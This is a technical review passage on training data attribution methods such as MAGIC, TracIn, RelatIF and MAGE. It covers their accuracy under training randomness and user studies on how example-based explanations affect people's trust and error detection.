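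Suppose removing one training example raises the average loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With R independent runs with the example and R without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/R). The effect is twice the standard error when R is 800, which takes 1,600 runs in total. Removing a group of examples has a larger effect, so it needs far fewer runs.

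The distributional view also captures effects that an average misses. Suppose the loss on a test input is 0.5 in every run with a certain training example, but without it the loss is 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The average is 0.5 either way, so the example's mean influence is zero, even though removing it makes the model's behaviour on this input unpredictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure such effects by the change in variance or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other (0.4 here). In their regression example, the training point whose removal most changed the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the distribution. They also note that the linear datamodeling score tests only mean influence.

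*f-INE* (2025) treats influence under training randomness as a hypothesis-testing problem. In its experiment on digits with 20% of the labels altered, the method found mislabelled images about as well as TracIn and somewhat better than influence functions. But the experiment ranked training images by self-influence, so it doesn't show whether the method would explain individual predictions better.

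Another way to handle randomness in training is to hold it fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) examines how one particular model would have turned out if the data had been different but the starting parameters and the order of the data had been the same. This is closer to what a user is literally asking, because their prediction came from a particular model. Averaging over seeds instead shows which examples tend to produce the prediction under the training procedure. An example can matter to one model by accident and have no effect on average, so an explanation should make clear whether it describes one model or the training procedure.

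### Near-exact scores and outliers

With the randomness fixed, it is possible to calculate influence almost exactly. MAGIC starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and works backwards through every training step, keeping track of how a small change in the parameters at that step would affect the final loss. For plain gradient descent, the influence of example i is

sum over the steps that used i of η × (a · g_i)

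where η is the step size per example, g_i is the example's gradient at that step and a is the gradient of the final test loss with respect to the parameters just after the step. TracIn has the same form but replaces a with the gradient of the test loss as it stood at that point in training.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1% of the data. The average linear datamodeling score was 0.97 for the fine-tuning of a language model with two billion parameters and 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods on the classifier. The score falls when more data is removed, because the effects of individual examples no longer add up. For one test input, the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so it is practical for studying a single prediction. But the method requires a smooth training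 procedure, in which a small change to the data weights has a predictable effect.

The method can also fail over long training runs. Lee and colleagues applied it to about 30,500 steps of a language model's training, and the numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting this growth made the scores finite, but they then predicted the effects of removing training examples little better than chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the linear datamodeling score was between 0.86 and 0.99.

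No one seems to have directly tested whether outliers still rank first for many inputs when the scores are this accurate, but the formula suggests that they could. As with TracIn, examples with large gradients have an advantage at every step, although the scores of examples that the model now fits well still include some influence from earlier steps.

The closest evidence comes from the windows that Lee and colleagues validated by retraining. Worked examples and single sums and products made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. So some kinds of data can have unusually large effects in both directions, and their concentration at both extremes need not be an estimation error. However, the test problems were all of one type and had the same format as the worked examples, so these blocks may simply have been relevant. The result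 doesn't show whether they would also have such large effects on unrelated inputs.

The scores of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated between training runs (a correlation of 0.09 at most), but the pattern for whole kinds of text reappeared. Naming the kind of text would therefore have been a more repeatable explanation than showing five particular blocks.

### A good average can hide a bad explanation

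A method with a good average score can still fail on the input someone wants explained. Chen and colleagues studied this while trying to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for large numbers of test inputs. Their method, MAGE, runs the backward calculation on combinations of inputs and reconstructs the individual scores from the results.

With 500 backward passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, MAGE's total relative error was 0.0045, but its average relative error per image was 0.447. Images with large influence scores dominate the total. If one test input's vector of scores has norm 100 and another's has norm 0.1, a method that is exact for the first and returns only zeros for the second has a total relative error of 0.001.

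Chen and colleagues then sorted the images by the length of their lists of scores. MAGE had a linear datamodeling score of 0.92 for the quarter with the longest lists and 0.35 for the quarter with the shortest. The exact scores reached 0.88 for the quarter with the shortest lists, so those images were not inherently unpredictable. SPELL, a second method that gives each image equal weight, scored 0.76 for the quarter with the longest lists and 0.59 for the quarter with the shortest.

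The length of an image's list followed the length of its test gradient almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.999). Test gradients are usually short when the model is confident, so the method probably did worst on confident predictions, where users are least likely to question the explanation.

### A procedure for a single prediction

The following procedure combines these tests, but none of the papers proposes it as a whole. It requires the ability to retrain the model, or at least to repeat its last stage of training.

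1. **Choose the comparison.** Note the predicted label and the runner-up, the label with the second-highest probability. Select a set of other inputs, including some with the same predicted label.
2. **Count repetitions.** Produce explanations for the other inputs with the same method, and count how often each displayed example appears in them.
3. **Remove and retrain.** Remove the displayed examples along with their near-copies. In separate runs, remove equally many random examples with the same labels, and equally many of the examples with the largest typical influence on the other inputs.
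4. **Repeat over seeds.** Use the same set of seeds for every condition, including the full data set, and report the spread as well as the average. To explain one particular model, also report the result for its own seed.
5. **Contrast with the runner-up.** For each removal, measure the change in the predicted label's lead over the runner-up, meaning the difference between their log-probabilities.

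For ten displayed examples, the average results might look like this:

| Examples removed | Change in loss on the test input | Average change on other inputs | Change in lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | +0.060 | +0.004 | −0.090 |
| Random | +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| Globally influential | +0.080 | +0.050 | −0.010 |

In this invented case, removing the displayed examples affects the test input thirty times as much as removing random ones, so the explanation is faithful. The effect is also fifteen times as large on this input as on others, so the explanation is specific. Removing the globally influential examples changes the loss even more, but it hardly changes the predicted label's lead over the runner-up. Those examples mostly make labels other than these two less likely, so they do little to explain why the model chose this label over the runner-up.

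The loss can rise on some other inputs and fall on others, so the third column should average the absolute changes. If the displayed examples appear in few other explanations but removing them has no more effect than removing random ones, the list varies between predictions without explaining this one. The display should then state that no small set of training examples accounts for the prediction.

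## What people do with the examples they are shown

The claim that outliers mislead users needs evidence of what people conclude from the examples they are shown. Retraining the model without those examples can show only whether a prediction depends on them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) cites an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involve human participants.

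A review of 97 user studies covered many kinds of explanation. The explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding. The effects on trust were also mixed.

### Trust and justified trust

Satisfaction is how much a person likes an explanation, and trust is how willing they are to rely on the model. Trust is justified to the extent that the person relies on correct predictions more than on wrong ones. Someone who understands the model can predict what it will do with a new input, or find and correct the cause of a mistake.

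Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 of them correct, and a user accepts or rejects each one. The user might respond to three displays as follows:

| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive examples | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Informative examples | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |

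Both kinds of example raise trust. The persuasive ones even lead to more right decisions, because the user accepts more predictions and the model is usually right. But the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10, so the user gets worse at telling them apart. With the informative examples, the gap grows to 70 points. A study can detect this difference only if it includes wrong predictions and reports their acceptance rate separately.

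If the argument against showing globally influential examples is right, users will either form false beliefs about what a prediction is based on or lose trust in sound predictions. To test for false beliefs, researchers have to check what users think the model does, for instance by asking them to predict its output on a changed input. To test for lost trust, they have to measure trust in correct predictions. Satisfaction scores and changes in average trust cannot establish either harm. To show that outliers in particular are to blame, researchers also have to compare them with other examples.

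### Trust in examples chosen by influence

In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019) asked 22 people, mainly researchers and students, to manage a water company's pipes. In each task, a neural network predicted that a pipe would fail the next year, and the participant decided whether to replace it. The researchers told participants that the model was either 90% or 55% accurate. The display showed the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither. Each pipe appeared as a line across a chart of size, length, age and failures. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

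With the 90% model, participants trusted predictions significantly more when they saw the top ten pipes, alone or with the bottom ten, than when they saw none. They also trusted predictions more when they saw the top ten than when they saw the bottom ten. With the 55% model, which pipes they saw, if any, made no significant difference to their trust.

Participants already knew each model's accuracy and trusted the better one more even without examples. The increase in trust for only the accurate model therefore does not show that the examples helped them decide which model to trust. For the poorer model, the lack of a significant effect in a group of 22 is weak evidence that the examples had no effect. The analysis covers trust ratings and physiological signals such as skin conductance, not whether participants replaced the right pipes or trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

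Zhou and colleagues describe the top ten pipes as the most similar to the test pipe and the bottom ten as the least similar. But a pipe can be influential without being similar, and the bottom ten may be the pipes that most opposed the prediction. The result therefore does not show whether people trusted the predictions because the displayed pipes were influential or because they looked similar.

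Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included faulty models as well as sound ones. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. The faulty classifiers relied on a signal that had nothing to do with the breed, such as a tag or a blurred background. Some participants saw training images ranked by raw influence, others saw another kind of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that such signals might be present. The median ratings were:

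| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Training images ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The influence ranking lowered the median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, but without a warning, it lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount. Participants became more cautious but no better at telling the models apart. The ranking would have seemed useful if the researchers had tested only faulty models.

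The drop for the sound model is the closest evidence that raw influence rankings can reduce people's trust in a model that deserves it. When participants received no warning, the sound model's median stayed at 4 with the two other kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues do not report how many of the displayed images were outliers, and they did not test a corrected ranking. They also estimated influence on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network, so the displayed images may not have been the ones that most influenced the network.

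Other evidence suggests that people do not always find raw influence lists strange. For the bachelor's thesis *A Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods*, de Kruif (2023) surveyed people with basic knowledge of computer science about a fact-checking model. Each question showed a claim and two lists of five training claims, one chosen by an influence method and the other by similarity. Participants chose the influence lists 32.5% more often. But to save time, de Kruif searched only training claims related to the test claim plus a random sample, which left out most of the outliers that a full search could have returned. The survey also measured preference, so it does not show that the lists helped anyone judge a claim.

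### Similar examples can make errors look reasonable

The usual remedy for irrelevant outliers is to show examples closer to the test input, but these can also mislead people. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed people handwritten digits with the labels a neural network had given them. One group also saw the three nearest training images and their labels, found using feature weights taken from the network. The other group saw three unrelated digits, so that both displays looked much the same.

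The errors were real, and in each one the network had chosen a close alternative. In one case, it classified a 6 as a 0, and the explanation showed training 0s that looked like 6s. Participants rated how much they agreed that each classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

In the first experiment, 165 people saw sets in which 3%, 30% or 60% of the classifications were wrong. Showing similar examples raised the average rating of wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82, but made no reliable difference to the rating of correct ones (4.67 without examples and 4.73 with them). The pattern was the same in the second experiment, with 184 people and error rates from 4% to 28%: the rating of wrong classifications rose from 1.24 to 1.40, while the ratings of correct ones were almost identical. Examples also made errors seem more correct in an earlier study by the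 same group, in which the error rate was 20%.

The effects are small, at about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Participants still rated the errors far below the midpoint of the scale, so most still recognized the digit. Almost everyone can read digits, though. A user who cannot check the answer, such as a patient looking at a scan, might rely more on the examples, but the experiments did not test this.

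The higher ratings also have a more favourable interpretation. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples showed the model working consistently from badly labelled data. Participants may have called an answer less wrong because they had correctly learned why the model made the mistake. They also rated how reasonable each classification was, which might have separated an understandable mistake from a correct answer, but the examples had no consistent effect on those ratings when the model was wrong. In the first experiment, examples made only correct classifications seem more reasonable, and only when 60% of the set was wrong.

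Similar examples had no significant effect on people's trust in the system or satisfaction with it in either experiment. Trust fell as the error rate rose, and confidence was highest in the groups that saw 3% or 4% errors. In the second experiment, the examples also did not change people's ratings of the system's overall correctness. So an explanation can make an individual error more acceptable without changing a person's opinion of the model, and a questionnaire about overall trust would not detect this effect.

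The examples in these experiments came from a nearest-neighbour search, not from RelatIF or the gradient cosine. The same risk may well apply to these corrections, because they tend to choose examples that resemble the test input, and similarly labelled examples of that kind made the errors seem more correct.

#### Which examples people see after a failure

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative examples were training drawings of the object the user had meant to draw. Comparative examples were similar-looking drawings of other objects.

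When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve these opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

The comparative examples may therefore have been more informative. A drawing of another object that resembles the user's drawing gives a possible reason for the failure, whereas typical drawings mainly show what kind of drawing the network would have recognized. A designer who chose between the two displays by asking users how capable the system seemed could pick the less informative one.

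#### Similar cases beside a discriminatory model

The clearest evidence of misplaced reliance comes from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* by Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026). They built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% that a model would get by predicting that everyone passes.

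Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who developed the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three most similar candidates in the training data, with their real exam results.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%) and were more satisfied with the explanation. Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the first group. No participant fully worked out what the model relied on.

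All the information on the display was true. The researchers deliberately showed the similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them, because most Black men in the data had passed and the predictions would have exposed the pattern. They chose the nearest neighbours by comparing the candidates' profiles, so the neighbours would have been the same for any model. These examples looked like reasons for the prediction but had no established connection to it.

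However, the third group saw the charts and the similar candidates together, so the study cannot show how much the examples contributed. A literature survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones.

Examples do not always have this effect. Ford and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues in which 33 people judged a tree-leaf classifier that was right 71% of the time. Some ways of displaying similar examples improved "appropriate trust", meaning trust that fits the model's performance. In another 2020 study, by Buçinca and colleagues, example-based explanations helped people judge the fat content of meals from photographs. Unlike the digit readers, participants in both studies might not have known the answers themselves, so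 the examples could also teach them about the subject.

### Can people find out what the model relies on?

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested whether people could diagnose a model's mistakes from examples chosen by relative influence. They planted misleading clues in film reviews, then trained a classifier on those reviews to tell positive from negative. For instance, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews so that the model would learn to treat those words as signs of praise. Other clues used first names or pronouns.

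Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models each completed three tasks. Each task used a different kind of explanation and a different kind of clue. The students saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews per task and tried to name the planted words. They could also write their own reviews and see how the model classified them.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average number of trial inputs | Average time in minutes |
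|---|---|---|---|
| Training reviews chosen by RelatIF | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words highlighted in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training reviews chosen by RelatIF, with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Participants shown only RelatIF's examples mostly gave up early. Film reviews are long, and the display did not show which part of a review had affected the prediction. Highlighting the influential words raised the success rate to 47.0%, so the training reviews could be useful once people knew where to look. This supports the idea that an example can be relevant to a prediction even when the user cannot interpret it.

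Nine people are too few for precise estimates, and because explanations were paired with clues at random, one method may have had easier clues. The low score does show that removing outliers from a list is not enough to make it useful for finding errors in the data. It is not evidence that the correction made the examples worse, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not include raw influence for comparison.

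### What practitioners expect from examples

The experiments gave people explanations and asked them to respond, but in ordinary work people may not look at explanations at all. None of the ten practitioners Nguyen and colleagues interviewed used or was familiar with training data attribution, the general term for tracing predictions to training examples. The doctor who wanted to see similar cases also said there was hardly time to look at explanations, and called back-and-forth interaction with the system "absolutely unrealistic". A busy reader may glance at a list of examples without forming any belief about why they are there. In that case, the premise that users take the examples as the specific grounds of the prediction is false.

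The end users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust the system. For one developer, explanations were instead a way to convince customers to accept the model's suggestions. A display that raised trust in every prediction would serve the developer's purpose but would not help the end users.

The same developer doubted that a single training example could be informative in a large data set and wanted information about whole collections of data. Nguyen and colleagues report that participants in both the interviews and their later survey generally preferred groups of examples to individual ones. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews don't measure how common each view is among practitioners.

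### No trial has compared raw and corrected rankings

No published trial appears to compare raw influence with relative influence or the gradient cosine by their effect on people's decisions. The claim that globally influential examples mislead users more than locally relevant ones is therefore untested. Barshan and colleagues cite earlier studies of user trust, but those studies cannot show whether relative influence, the correction Barshan and colleagues propose, helps users.

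The indirect evidence is inconclusive. The dog-breed study suggests that raw influence rankings can lower trust in a sound model, while the digit experiments show that similar examples can make wrong predictions seem more correct. Correcting the rankings could therefore reduce the first harm but increase the second. Neither study tested whether people believed the displayed examples were the specific reasons for the prediction.

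A direct trial could show several groups the same correct and wrong predictions, but with different examples. One group would see no examples, and the others would see examples chosen by raw influence, RelatIF, gradient cosine or plain similarity search. Participants would accept or reject each prediction, then predict how the model would classify changed inputs. Each person would need to see many explanations, so that those given the raw influence ranking had a chance to notice the same outliers recurring.

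Such a trial with five groups would need about 875 participants, more than ten times as many as the bar-exam study. This is because a comparison of two groups needs roughly 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size in the first digit experiment.
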